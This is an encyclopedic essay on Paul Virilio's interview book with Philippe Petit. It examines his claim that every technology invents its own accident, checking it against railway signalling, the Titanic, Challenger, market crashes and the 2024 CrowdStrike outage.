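# Paul Virilio's Politics of the Very Worst: the 1996 interview with Philippe Petit on accidents, speed and progress

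## The interview, its participants and its plan

In *Politics of the Very Worst*, a book-length interview, the French philosopher and journalist Philippe Petit questions the French urbanist and philosopher Paul Virilio (1932–2018) about speed, computer networks and the accidents that new technologies bring. Virilio's central claim is that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck. He extends this claim to telecommunications, which he thinks make possible an accident that would strike most of the world at once. In response, he wanted a public critique of progress, and in other writings he proposed a museum of technological failures.

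Textuel, in Paris, published the French original, Virilio and Petit's *Cybermonde, la politique du pire*, in 1996 and reprinted it in 1998. The 108-page book was the third in the series "Conversations pour demain" ("Conversations for tomorrow"). Cátedra, in Madrid, published a Spanish edition, *El cibermundo, la política de lo peor*, in 1997. Semiotext(e), an American press with a long list of French theory, published the English version, Virilio's *Politics of the Very Worst*, in January 1999. Michael Cavaliere translated it, and Sylvère Lotringer, who had already published a book of conversations with Virilio, edited it.

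*Remembering Paul Virilio*, a tribute to his work, groups the book with his other long interviews rather than with monographs such as *Speed and Politics*. The interview format affects how much support a reader can expect for each claim. In *Cybermonde, la politique du pire de Paul Virilio* (1999), Andrea Martinez, a reviewer at the University of Ottawa, warns that the text is full of wordplay, has no didactic purpose, and does not teach computing to the standards of the exact sciences. Martinez still recommends it to anyone who wants a public debate about technology.

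### The title

In French, *la politique du pire* is the tactic of letting a situation get worse, or making it worse, in the hope of gaining from the collapse. A party practises it when it brings down a moderate government it could have tolerated, because it expects chaos to win it supporters. The English title translates the phrase word for word, so a reader may miss the idiom and think it just means "the worst kind of politics". It also drops the word *Cybermonde* ("cyberworld"), the only sign on the cover that the book is about networks.

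Martinez calls the title deliberately provocative. Virilio does not hope for a collapse, so the title cannot describe his own programme. The journalist David Dufresne asked him about the book in an interview that circulated in English as *Cyberesistance Fighter* (1999), and Virilio replied that people who like technology have to resist whatever is regressive in it. The idiom fits better as an accusation against the builders and promoters of the cyberworld, who connect everything to everything without asking how it might fail, and so behave as if they wanted the worst.

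One passage in the book suggests a milder sense of "the worst". Aesop is supposed to have said that the tongue is both the best and the worst of things, and Virilio says the same of information. *Cronosofías y Cibermundo*, by the Spanish scholar Pinar Agudiez Calvo, quotes the remark from page 67 of the Spanish edition. On this reading, the worst is paired with the best, and Virilio chooses to dwell on the worst. When Petit asks about his pessimism, Virilio says roughly that if he overdoes it a little, it is because almost nobody else is doing the job.

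### Virilio and Petit

Virilio was the son of a Breton mother and an Italian communist father, and he spent the war in Nantes. In *L'administration de la peur* (2010), his book of conversations with Richard, he recalled that one morning in 1940 residents heard the Germans had reached Orléans, and by noon German trucks were driving past. The Allies bombed Nantes on 16 and 23 September 1943, when he was eleven. In an interview with the magazine *Ajoblanco*, Futoransky's *Interview + Glossary with Virilio* (1999), he put the damage at 8,000 buildings and said that a child thinks of a city as indestructible; after the raids he no longer trusted his eyes.

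These memories are the source of two of his lasting themes, speed as a means of seizing power and the sudden loss of a whole city. They also explain his tone. In another interview, Armitage's *From Modernism to Hypermodernism and Beyond* (1999), he called his view of technology "catastrophic, not catastrophist", because he had lived through total war rather than merely imagined it. His childhood is a good explanation of why he looks for disasters, but it doesn't establish whether computer networks really resemble a bombed city.

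Virilio trained in art. He made stained glass, working with Henri Matisse and Georges Braque, and attended the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's lectures on perception. From 1957 to 1965 he photographed the German bunkers along the Atlantic coast, and with the architect Claude Parent he designed a church at Nevers in the form of a bunker. After the revolt of May 1968, students at the École Spéciale d'Architecture in Paris asked for him as a teacher, and he stayed there until the late 1990s. He had no training as an architect, as John Armitage notes in *Beyond Postmodernism?*, a survey of his work, and he preferred to call himself an urbanist. His concern with the city shapes the interview with Petit, in which he asks what any new network does to people who share a place.

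Virilio converted to Christianity at about eighteen, in the company of worker-priests, Catholic clergy who took factory jobs. He told Armitage that he lived his faith in daily life and had no gift for writing about it. But he drew on the Book of Genesis, where Jacob wrestles all night with an angel, when he discussed technology with Futoransky. In his telling, Jacob stays on his feet and does not fight to kill, and he said people should deal with technology in the same way instead of kneeling to it. In the same conversation, he denied being against technology or wanting to go back to the wheelbarrow.

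The interviewer, Philippe Petit, was born in 1951, holds a doctorate in philosophy and worked as a journalist. He is not the tightrope walker of the same name who crossed between the towers of the World Trade Center in 1974. CiNii's *Conversations pour demain*, a Japanese library catalogue listing for the Textuel series, credits him with nearly all the volumes it lists, including conversations with the psychoanalyst Julia Kristeva and the historian Henry Rousso, and one with the philosopher Dominique Lecourt on the future of progress. He also interviewed the sociologist Jean Baudrillard for the book *Paroxysm*, from which Petit (2008) is an extract. He did more than ask Virilio questions; Martinez reports that he called Virilio a modern Rousseau of technical culture, after the eighteenth-century philosopher who doubted that the arts and sciences had improved anyone.

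### The moment of Windows 95

Microsoft launched its Windows 95 operating system in August 1995 with one of the largest advertising campaigns in the computer industry up to that time. Politicians in the United States and Europe were promising "information superhighways", high-capacity networks that would carry television, telephone calls and data into every home. That same year, Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Being Digital*, an optimistic forecast of digital life that a reviewer in *New Left Review* later contrasted with Virilio's gloom. Virilio also published a short commentary that year, *Red alert in cyberspace!*, in the journal *Radical Philosophy*.

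Virilio tells Petit in the book that "we" have just lost the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who died in November 1995, so they were probably talking within months of the launch of Windows 95. When Dufresne asked whether he was exaggerating, Virilio answered that if he had become a Cassandra, it was because the publicity for Windows 95 had grown so strong that he could only "cry foul". In Greek legend, nobody believed Cassandra's true prophecies. Three years later Virilio rejected the comparison, telling Futoransky that his role was to resist global publicity.

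The book therefore argues against an advertising campaign. Virilio says little in it about what networks are good for because of that occasion, not because he weighed their benefits against their harms.

In the book, Virilio also calls the Internet the fruit of the Pentagon, and he told Dufresne that its forerunner, Arpanet, was meant to withstand the electromagnetic effects of a nuclear war. The Pentagon's research agency did pay for Arpanet, but the network's designers mainly wanted to let research centres share scarce computers. The work on communications that could survive a nuclear attack was a separate project at the RAND Corporation.

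### The four parts

Martinez goes through the book part by part.

"From the transport revolution to the transmission revolution" traces the link between speed and political power from the horse, the ship and the train to electromagnetic waves. Virilio thinks the older vehicles were at least compatible with democracy, while electromagnetic waves give an almost divine power. He cites radio and cinema under fascism and the computerised Gulf War of 1991.

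"The loss of the world, or how to find one's own body again" is about the city. Virilio fears that telework and the Internet will break up the community of people who are physically present in favour of people far away, and that people will no longer use their bodies to move around.

"Some good reasons to join the resistance" discusses ways to resist what Virilio calls the tyranny of real time and make the world habitable again. Martinez places the idea of the accident here, as what finally reveals the damage progress has done.

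"From probable war to the recovered landscape" returns to war, with the Gulf and Yugoslavia as examples, and also criticizes money that no longer has material form. Martinez finds that it mostly repeats earlier themes.

Virilio reaches the accident late in the interview, after working through speed and the city. A reader who knows only the sentence about the shipwreck has his conclusion but lacks most of the steps that lead to the idea of a worldwide accident.

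### Five terms

The philosophical terms *substance* and *accident* go back to Aristotle. A thing's substance is what it necessarily is, and an accident is whatever belongs to it only contingently. A ship that could never float would not be a ship, but a ship need not be red. In ordinary speech, an accident is a mishap. Virilio applies "substance" to technical objects and uses both senses of "accident" together, which lets him ask whether a shipwreck is as incidental to ships as their colour.

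*Real time* is transmission with no noticeable delay, so that people far apart can respond to events as they happen. Telephone calls and live television work this way. Virilio's example in the book is the automatic quotation of share prices in New York, Tokyo and London.

Virilio uses *absolute speed* to mean the speed of electromagnetic waves, about 300,000 kilometres per second in a vacuum. Unlike the speed of a train, it is a limit that no later technology will exceed. At that speed a message takes about seven hundredths of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, so users don't notice the delay.

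Virilio moves from this physical limit to a political claim, which Dufresne quotes back to him, that absolute speed is also absolute power. The physical limit does not support that conclusion. If everyone's messages travel equally fast, speed alone gives nobody an advantage, and power depends on who owns or watches the network. Dufresne made a similar objection, that every Internet user can send as well as receive. Virilio granted the point and turned to surveillance by the American National Security Agency, which is an argument more about control than about speed.

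*Dromology*, from the Greek *dromos* (a race or running), is Virilio's word for the study of how speed shapes politics and society. He set it out in *Speed and Politics* (1977). Its central thesis, which he repeats to Petit, is that power is inseparable from wealth and wealth from speed. In his view, those who move troops, goods or news faster than their rivals come to rule them. Armitage reports that Virilio wanted a political economy of speed in addition to the existing political economy of wealth. Despite its scientific name, dromology has no agreed measurements or tests, and it works better as a question to ask about history than as a body of results.

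### Passages open to checking

Readers without the book can check much of it through other people's quotations. Agudiez Calvo, who admires Virilio, quotes it most fully and gives page numbers from the 1997 Spanish edition.

| Subject of the passage | Page in the Spanish edition |
|---|---|
| Networks and a humanity reduced to uniformity | 14 |
| Power, wealth and speed | 17 |
| Ubiquity, instantaneity and immediacy as divine attributes | 19 |
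| The need to criticise technology; no gain without loss | 35–36 |
| The Internet as a product of the Pentagon | 38–39 |
| The virtual city and the loss of one's own body | 42–48 |
| Information as the best and the worst of things | 67 |
| Babel, pessimism and resistance | 78–79 |
| The "accident of accidents" | 89–90 |
| Iraqi soldiers who surrendered to a drone | 99 |

The order of these pages agrees with Martinez's outline. Martinez also quotes the thesis about power, wealth and speed from page 15 of the French original, so that sentence can be compared with the Spanish quotation. The French has *inséparable* twice. The Spanish has *improrrogable*, "that cannot be extended", instead of the first *inséparable*, which makes no sense there and must be a slip by the translator, the printer or the person quoting. The error is small, but it is a reason to prefer the French wherever both exist.

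Renata Maldonado da Silva Lyra, a Brazilian reviewer with little patience for Virilio's pessimism, provides a second source for what the book says about the accident that affects the whole world. Lyra's *El Cibermondo, la política del peor* quotes a sentence on it from the Spanish edition, without a page number. In the interviews with Dufresne, Futoransky and Armitage, Virilio often puts the same ideas more plainly than he does to Petit. Those interviews are evidence of what he thought in those years, but not of the book's wording.

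## Why inventing the ship also invents the shipwreck

"When you invent the ship, you also invent the shipwreck," Virilio tells Petit on page 89 of the English edition. He also pairs the plane with the plane crash and electricity with electrocution, and concludes that every technology carries its own "negativity", which people invent along with the progress. Just before the line about the ship, he calls the accident "an inverted miracle" and "a revelation". He seems to mean that people learn something from a wreck that they could not see, or preferred not to see, while the ship was afloat. The sociologist Featherstone quotes the passage at length in *Speed and Violence*, and The Philosophical Salon's *Pure Jet Lag* (2018), an essay written after Virilio's death, quotes the ship sentence in the same words.

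### Earlier versions

Virilio had already made this argument thirteen years earlier in *Pure War* (1983), a book of conversations with Lotringer, where he paired boats with shipwrecks, locomotives with derailments and the highway with pile-ups of three hundred cars. *The invention of the boat was the invention of shipwrecks* (2015), an online extract from the 2008 edition, includes his general rule that every technology "produces, provokes, programs a specific accident". To provoke an accident is to bring it on, while to program one is to fix it in advance, so the rule is ambiguous, and the later sentence about the ship is just as ambiguous. Virilio added that he expected no "neolithic regression", so people who carry on with technology have to think about the object and its accident together.

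Virilio returned to the idea in *The Museum of Accidents*, an essay published in the magazine *Art Press* in April 1986, less than three months after the space shuttle Challenger exploded. In the essay, which is also a plan for a museum, he says that anyone who acquires a tool also acquires a particular danger. He treats weapons as the reverse case, because an arms maker wants the disaster and works to make it bigger, while a shipbuilder wants to prevent the wreck.

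By 1995 Virilio had turned the example of the ship into a general rule for examining new technologies. In *La Vitesse de libération*, translated as *Open Sky*, Virilio (1995) argues that people should look for the "original accident" of a new technology before it becomes obvious to everyone. He was writing about data gloves and data suits, which let a user touch things at a distance, and he named the computer virus as a first example of what could go wrong with electronic circuits.

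The interview with Petit adds an explicit argument for the claim, and a short history of how engineers learn from wrecks.

### From substance to shipwreck

The argument is on pages 92–93 of the English edition. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. No substance can exist without an accident.
2. A technical object, such as a ship, is a substance.
3. So every technical object generates its own specific accident: the ship the shipwreck, the train the train wreck, the plane the plane crash.

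Virilio took the opening premise from Nicholas of Cusa, a fifteenth-century German cardinal and philosopher whom he quotes in *La Vitesse de libération*. Nicholas held that an accident cannot exist without a substance, and that every substance must have some accidents. This is plausible, since every real ship has some colour.

The premise about technical objects is weaker, because Aristotle doubted that manufactured things were substances in the full sense. A ship, for example, gets its form from a builder rather than from anything in the wood. But this matters little to the argument, since manufactured things plainly have contingent properties too.

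The main problem with the argument is that "accident" means a contingent property in Cusa's principle but a mishap in the conclusion. A red ship that never sinks satisfies the principle, because its color is a contingent property. The principle also guarantees only that a ship has some accidents, not that shipwreck is one of them. And if shipwreck belonged to ships necessarily, it would not be an accident in the philosophical sense, which is a property a thing could lack.

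Readers of the English version can miss the wordplay, and with it the weak point of the argument, because they will probably take "accident" to mean a mishap from the start. The French word has the same two meanings, but French readers are more likely to notice both because French pupils study philosophy in their last year at school.

Virilio made this shift deliberately. In both *Pure War* and *La Vitesse de libération*, he says the old relation has reversed, with the accident becoming necessary and the substance contingent. He asserts this more than he argues for it. Insurance offers him some support, since crashes are nearly certain across a whole fleet even though chance decides whether any one car crashes. An insurer can estimate fairly well how many cars will crash next year without knowing which ones.

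There is also a better argument for his conclusion, one that doesn't rely on the double meaning. A ship floats because its hull keeps water out, so a large enough hole will sink it. The same fact explains how the ship works and how it fails. Medieval logicians used the word *proprium* for a feature that follows from what a thing is without being part of its definition, and their stock example was the human ability to laugh. Being able to sink is roughly a *proprium* of ships in this sense. This gives Virilio a real link between the invention and its failure, but inventing the ship creates only the vulnerability, and a wreck also requires a cause such as a rock or a careless captain.

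### Possible, inevitable or too costly

Virilio's sentence could mean that shipwrecks become possible once there are ships, that a shipwreck will happen sooner or later, or that shipwrecks do more harm than ships do good. People who quote it often shift between these claims.

The claim that an invention makes its own accident possible is nearly a truism, though a useful one for a designer who has thought only about success. It fits some of Virilio's examples better than others. Nobody could die in a train wreck before there were trains, but lightning killed people long before anyone built a generator.

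A wreck can be possible without being inevitable, as a simple calculation (not Virilio's own) illustrates. If every voyage carries the same risk *p* and no voyage affects another, the chance of at least one wreck in *n* voyages is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Risk per voyage | Chance of a wreck in 1,000 voyages | Chance of a wreck in 1,000,000 voyages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
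| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 63% |

A wreck is possible in every case in the table, but in one of them it will almost certainly not happen. If the risk stayed constant and ships sailed for ever, the chance of a wreck would approach 100%, and Virilio would be right. But risks can fall. If a fleet had a 10% chance of a wreck in its first year and halved that chance every year afterwards, its chance of ever having a wreck would be only about 19%, however long it sailed. Whether a shipwreck is inevitable therefore depends on how much people sail and how fast they make sailing safer, and nobody can work that out from the idea of a ship.

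In 1986 Virilio called the accident "unusual and yet inevitable", but he tells Petit that scientists and technicians have a duty to avoid it at all costs. The remarks are compatible if he thought that some accident was bound to happen but any particular one could be prevented.

Virilio gives little support to the claim that the harm outweighs the good. Supporting it would require comparing the losses with the passengers and cargo that arrived safely, and his argument about substance includes no such comparison. He refused to go back to a world without machines, which suggests that he did not believe the claim, at least about ships and trains.

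### Learning from wrecks

Virilio also makes a more hopeful claim, which people quote much less often. He tells Petit that technologies can develop only "through the analysis and surpassing of these accidents". He gives the railway block system and the SOS signal as examples, but gets the history of both wrong.

According to Virilio, the early European railways regulated their traffic badly and accidents multiplied, until railway engineers met in Brussels in 1880 and invented the block system, which divides a line into sections and lets only one train at a time into each. Before that, railways kept trains apart by time. Rail Engineer's *Railway 200*, a history of signalling, describes how a "policeman" beside the track showed a danger signal for about five minutes after a train had passed, then a caution signal, then a clear one. He could not know whether the earlier train had broken down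 further along.

William Fothergill Cooke, one of the inventors of the electric telegraph, proposed the remedy in an 1842 pamphlet. According to *Historical Sketch*, a chapter of an 1877 textbook, a railway first used it in 1844, on the line between Norwich and Yarmouth, which it divided into five sections. *On the Fixed Signals of Railways*, an engineers' paper from 1874, described the method as thirty years old and credited it to Cooke. The reference article *Absolute block signalling* reports that the system covered 44% of British lines by 1872 and 75% by the end of that decade. Virilio may have had in mind the International Railway Congress, which did first meet in Brussels. The New Zealand Railways Magazine's *International Railway Congress* (1937) puts the attendance at delegates from 19 governments and 131 railway administrations. But they met in 1885, when most British lines already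 used the system, so they could not have invented it.

Virilio is wrong by about six years when he says that people developed SOS after the Titanic sank in April 1912. An international conference in Berlin adopted the signal in 1906, in a treaty reproduced in ITU's *Convention Radiotélégraphique internationale* (2016). It came into force in July 1908. The liner Slavonia sent SOS when it was wrecked off the Azores in June 1909, according to Encyclopedia Titanica, and two steamers came to its aid. But British operators mostly ignored the new signal. Snopes recounts that the Titanic's operator began with the older call, CQD, and added SOS only after his junior joked that it might be his last chance to send it.

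The loss of the Titanic did change how ships had to be equipped and run. She had carried lifeboat places for only about half the people on board, which the rules of the time allowed. The first international convention on safety at sea, agreed in 1914, required passenger ships to carry enough lifeboats for everyone and to hold drills, as HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea* explains. British rules also called for higher watertight walls inside the hull. In the United States, Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912, which required operators to hold a federal licence and ships to listen constantly for distress calls, according to Fanelli's *The Titanic and the Law* (2024). The Californian, the nearest known ship to the Titanic, had missed her distress calls because the Californian's only radio operator had gone to bed.

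These mistakes don't affect the sentence about the shipwreck, which does not depend on any date, but they count against the word "only" in Virilio's claim about progress. Cooke worked out the block system by thinking about what could go wrong on a busy line, and the delegates in Berlin agreed on a distress signal before any disaster on the scale of the Titanic had forced them to.

The real history suggests instead that accidents pushed railways to adopt safety systems that already existed. In June 1889 part of an excursion train rolled backwards near Armagh, in the north of Ireland, and hit the train behind it, killing about eighty people. The railway was still separating its trains by time. Within months Parliament made the block system compulsory on passenger lines, 47 years after Cooke proposed it in his pamphlet. William Robinson invented track circuits, which detect a train electrically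 through the rails, in 1872. Rail Engineer reports that British railways took them up widely only after signallers' errors caused collisions at Hawes Junction in 1910 and at Quintinshill in 1915, where 226 people died.

In these cases people had the remedy before the disaster but paid for it only afterward. Other cases are closer to Virilio's description. At Abbots Ripton in 1876, snow and ice jammed a signal arm inside its slotted post, in the position that meant the line was clear, and a serious accident followed. The accident exposed a fault in the design, and the railways then gave up that type of signal and stopped leaving signals at "clear" by default. But when a remedy is already available, the failure to adopt it usually has more to do with money and habit than with the nature of trains.

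### Challenger: the machine or its managers

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Virilio attributes the disaster to the machine, telling Petit that the explosion revealed "the original accident of the engine", much as the wreck of the first ocean liner had done for ships.

Ten years earlier, in *The Museum of Accidents*, he had given a different account. He blamed NASA's complacency and its "derisory estimation of the probable risks". He also blamed the mixture of technologies, with an advanced shuttle bolted to a huge tank of liquid hydrogen and to two boosters that he thought little better than the German V-2 rockets of the Second World War. He found it more surprising that the thing had taken off at all. The comparison with the V-2 is poor because the V-2 burned liquid fuel and the boosters burned solid fuel. But he was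 right to suspect the managers, and he published his suspicion about two months before the official inquiry reported.

That inquiry, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traced the explosion to a joint between two segments of a booster. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint against hot gas. The commission found that the design was faulty and that managers at NASA and the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a tolerable risk. Thiokol's engineers opposed launching in the cold, and the company at first advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, but its management reversed that advice. The people who made the final decision did not know about this, and the commission concluded that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

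In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, one of the commissioners, reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, he pointed out, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses. Over that many flights, the engineers' figure implies a 74% chance of at least one loss, and the managers' figure a chance of about 0.1%. A shuttle disaster was therefore likely but not certain, and the engineers had a good idea of how likely it was.

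The joint's bad design made this accident possible, and the decision to launch on a freezing morning made it far more likely. Neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint worked. A different rocket would not have failed in that way, however badly its managers behaved. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, notes that the commission's emphasis on bad communication came to dominate later accounts, and that journalists and academics mostly relied on the commission's own evidence.

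Virilio could reply that managers, schedules and budgets are part of the technology, because nobody can fly a shuttle without them. That is reasonable, but it changes his claim. If "the shuttle" includes everyone who runs it, any human error counts as the shuttle's own accident, and no inquiry could clear the technology of blame. It is also harder to say what NASA should have done differently, which was the point of his complaint in 1986.

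After the disaster NASA redesigned the joint, and it did not fail again in the remaining 110 flights. Columbia was lost in 2003 because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. This fits Virilio's picture of engineers overcoming one accident after another, but it also shows that fixing one fault gives little assurance against the next.

### Accidents that keep the system going

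Featherstone draws a less comfortable conclusion from the same examples. If engineers use each crash to improve the machine, then the crash helps the system that produced it to continue. He compares this with the French thinker René Girard's account of the scapegoat, in which a community close to general violence restores order by turning on a single victim. In Featherstone's reading, local accidents release dangerous excess energy and speed in small amounts. He doubts whether an event that so regularly helps the system should be called an accident, and he believes that Virilio was well aware of the irony.

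The objection matters because Virilio wants the accident to be a revelation. After the Titanic sank, investigators could have asked whether companies should be racing ever larger liners through waters with icebergs. The reforms dealt mainly with lifeboats, radio, hulls and ice patrols. The liners kept sailing, passengers had more reason to trust them because they were safer, and the larger question faded. Similarly, NASA was flying shuttles again by September 1988, less than three years after the Challenger disaster.

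Still, the scapegoat comparison goes too far. Accidents often help a system survive, but that doesn't mean they happen for that purpose, and sometimes they don't help at all. The fire that destroyed the airship Hindenburg in New Jersey in 1937 killed 36 people and ended the airship passenger trade. Nor is stability bad in itself, since a railway becomes more stable when it kills fewer people after each inquiry.

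This kind of learning also depends on the accident staying local. Investigators could study the Titanic because other ships were still afloat to pick up the survivors and, later, to carry the new lifeboats.

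## Speed, globalization and the accident that happens everywhere at once

Virilio fears an accident that would happen everywhere at once. His argument starts from the central thesis of dromology, that power is inseparable from wealth and wealth from speed. The Argentine researcher Mallamaci (2020), in *Conectados, demasiado conectados*, quotes a longer version from the Spanish edition, where Virilio adds that power always means controlling a territory through messengers, transport and transmission. Virilio's examples are the great sea powers and the cavalry, and he notes that the first Roman bankers were knights.

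The Roman example counts against Virilio. By the end of the Republic a knight needed property worth 400,000 sesterces and rarely fought on horseback, so wealth brought the title and speed had little to do with it. Dutch merchants in the seventeenth century grew rich with the fluyt, a slow ship that carried a large cargo with a small crew. Other cases support Virilio better. In 1850 Paul Julius Reuter used pigeons to carry share prices across a gap in the telegraph lines between Brussels and Aachen, and they beat the train by hours. He lost this advantage once the telegraph closed the gap. Speed can make people rich while their competitors lack it, but this doesn't make speed and wealth "inseparable".

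### From faster trains to a global accident

On pages 92–93 of the English edition, Virilio argues that faster transport multiplied accidents, so people had to invent controls such as speed limits. Telecommunication has since reached absolute speed, he says, and people all over the world can now act at the same moment, so a failure no longer has to be confined to one place. He concludes that there is a risk of a "global accident", which would affect the entire planet or at least, as Featherstone transcribes it, "the majority of people concerned by these technologies".

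Those accidents are very different in size. In 1996 little more than 1% of the world's people used the Internet, so a failure could have affected most of its users but almost no one else. In the sentence Lyra quotes from elsewhere in the book, Virilio drops the qualification and speaks of an accident that immediately affects the whole world.

Virilio gives no concrete description of the accident in the book, as Llorca Abad (2007) notes in *Globalización, cronopolítica y propaganda de guerra*, a Spanish thesis on Virilio. On page 53 of the Spanish edition, Virilio says only that it will make people slow down or go back, and on page 102 he allows that it might be a war. The forecast is therefore hard to test, because almost any large failure can count as a sign of it, while a decade without one doesn't count against it.

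Virilio stresses to Petit the "imperious necessity to anticipate in a rational way" a global accident, which he says has nothing to do with the Apocalypse. He compares it to the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, a Soviet nuclear plant, and suggests that interactive telecommunications could do the kind of damage that badly managed radioactivity does. Three years later he told Futoransky that interactivity is to information what radioactivity is to energy. During the financial crisis of 2008 he told the journalists Courtois and Guerrin that Chernobyl had begun the era of global accidents.

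Chernobyl is a poor example of an accident that happens everywhere at once, because its fallout travelled by wind and workers at a Swedish power station detected it two days later. Some of the harm came from slow information. The Soviet authorities waited about a day and a half to evacuate the nearest town, and children elsewhere kept drinking contaminated milk.

The comparison works better as a description of a chain reaction. If each failure in a network causes 0.9 further failures on average, one initial failure leads to about ten in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) before the failures die out. If each causes 1.1 others, the number can keep growing until nothing is left to fail. Speed doesn't enter into this calculation, but it determines how long each round takes and therefore how much time people have to interrupt the process. Operators of nuclear reactors have enough time because a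 small share of the neutrons, under 1%, appear seconds later than the rest. Without that delay, the power would rise too fast for the control rods to stop it.

### Speed or shared dependence

Virilio changes what he means by "speed" halfway through his argument. A fast train is dangerous because doubling its speed quadruples the energy of a collision. A message does no damage by impact, however fast it travels. When Virilio turns to networks, he uses "speed" to mean the absence of delay, so he needs a separate reason to think it is dangerous.

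Instant communication is also older than the danger Virilio describes. Guglielmo Marconi sent a radio signal across the Atlantic in 1901, and radio waves travelled as fast then as they do now. If absolute speed were enough to cause a global accident, the risk would have existed for most of the twentieth century. By 1996, though, far more people and machines relied on the same networks, and computers had begun to act on incoming signals without waiting for a person.

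A simple calculation, again not Virilio's, separates dependence from speed. In it, 100 users each have their own system, and another 100 all share one. Every system has a 1% chance of failing each year, and the separate systems fail independently.

| In one year | 100 separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of users who lose service | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one user loses service | 63% | 1% |
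| Chance that all 100 lose service together | practically zero | 1% |

The expected losses are the same, but only the second group can lose everything in one day. That may be much worse than 100 separate losses, because nobody would have a working system to lend. But the shared system may be safer to begin with, since 100 users can pay for better engineers than one can. None of this depends on how fast the system works, and a town with a single well runs the same kind of risk.

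The physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont attacked Virilio's use of speed on other grounds. *Intellectual Impostures* (1997), their book on French writers who misuse science, has a chapter on him. One of their examples is his description of "dromospheric space" by the "logistic equation", which he takes to be mass multiplied by velocity. The logistic equation describes how a population grows towards a limit, and mass times velocity is momentum. Virilio's defenders reply that Sokal and Bricmont wrongly group him with postmodernists, with whom he had little in common, and that his work is closer to poetics than to physics. He told Dufresne that he was an "art critic of technologies".

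The defence is fair to his metaphors, but a writer who accepts it can't also claim the authority of physics. His mistakes don't undermine the argument for the global accident, which needs only one physical fact, that no signal travels faster than light, and Virilio has that right. But he overstates what follows from it. On page 53 of the Spanish edition he says that history has hit the barrier of real time, after the sound barrier and the heat barrier, and that there will be no more acceleration. Signals in glass fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, and computers need time to respond, so people have kept trying to make communication faster. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a straighter cable between Chicago and New Jersey, reportedly at a cost of $300 million, to save traders a few milliseconds.

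### Three failures

Virilio's example is the stock market crash of October 1987, which he blames on computerized trading (p. 91 of the Spanish edition). In an interview with Carlos Oliveira from the time of the book, he called the crash a possible symptom of the coming global accident. He later described the mechanism to Futoransky as one market pushing the next down. In a later interview with Vice, he called stock market crashes "integral accidents" because they set off other accidents.

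Every major stock market fell in October 1987. American shares lost 22.6% on 19 October and took almost two years to regain their earlier peak. The crash spread from market to market as exchanges opened. Hong Kong and London fell before New York opened, and Tokyo had its worst day on the 20th. Computers probably made the fall in New York steeper, because many funds followed programmed rules for selling more as prices dropped. Yet Hong Kong and Australia, where such trading was rare, lost over 40% in October, about twice as much as the United States. Fast communication helped spread fear, but it doesn't explain why the markets with less automatic trading fell further.

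The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 fits Virilio's idea of a speed accident more closely. Steve Matthewman uses it in *Accidentology* to assess Virilio's theory, because people have taken it as an early sign of the integral accident. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an American fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program that set its rate of selling by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index was soon almost 1,000 points down on the day, about 9%, and a few shares briefly sold for a cent.

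Prices had largely recovered by three o'clock, and the Dow ended the day about 3% down. The worst of the damage stayed in American markets. Europe's main exchanges had already closed for the evening, so local time still offered some protection.

The speed of the selling, rather than the speed of light, was a cause of the crash. According to the American regulators who investigated it, the same fund had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, and this time it took twenty minutes. Contracts were being sold faster than buyers were willing to buy them. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange in Chicago automatically stopped trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with helping to unsettle the market by placing orders he meant to cancel.

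Matthewman credits Virilio with drawing attention to such accidents, but criticises him for preferring suggestion to evidence and for studying speed without studying wealth. The second criticism is awkward for Virilio because his first premise is that speed and wealth are linked. In the 2010 crash, somebody chose to sell without regard to price, and trading firms had bought fast machines because they made money from them. Matthewman adds that crises are endemic to the economic system. Markets did crash long before they had computers, as New York's did in 1929, when traders relied on telephones, the telegraph and borrowed money.

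On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. The software tried to read a 21st item of data when it had received only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters on several continents lost service within the same few hours, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

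The CrowdStrike outage comes closest to an accident that happens everywhere at once, but it left most of the world's computers unaffected. Microsoft estimated that it hit under 1% of Windows machines. Apple and Linux computers kept working, and China largely escaped because few organisations there used CrowdStrike. Restoring nearly all the affected machines took about ten days because technicians often had to restart them by hand.

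A fast network delivered the fault, but the failure was so large because many organizations depended on the same software and CrowdStrike sent this kind of update to all its customers at once. It could have tried the update on a small group first and stopped when it failed. Afterwards it began releasing such updates in stages. Virilio's warning was useful here, because engineers who had asked how the update might fail everywhere would have had a reason to release it more slowly. But neither this failure nor the Flash Crash met his own minimum for a global accident, which was that it affect most of the people who use the technology.

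### A world that feels too small

Virilio thinks instant communication does harm even when nothing breaks. He says globalization shrinks the world. He told Dufresne that future generations may feel a "great internment" on an Earth too small for the speed of its transport and transmissions. The publisher's summary of Virilio's book describes this as an end of the world, in the sense that people discover the world is finite.

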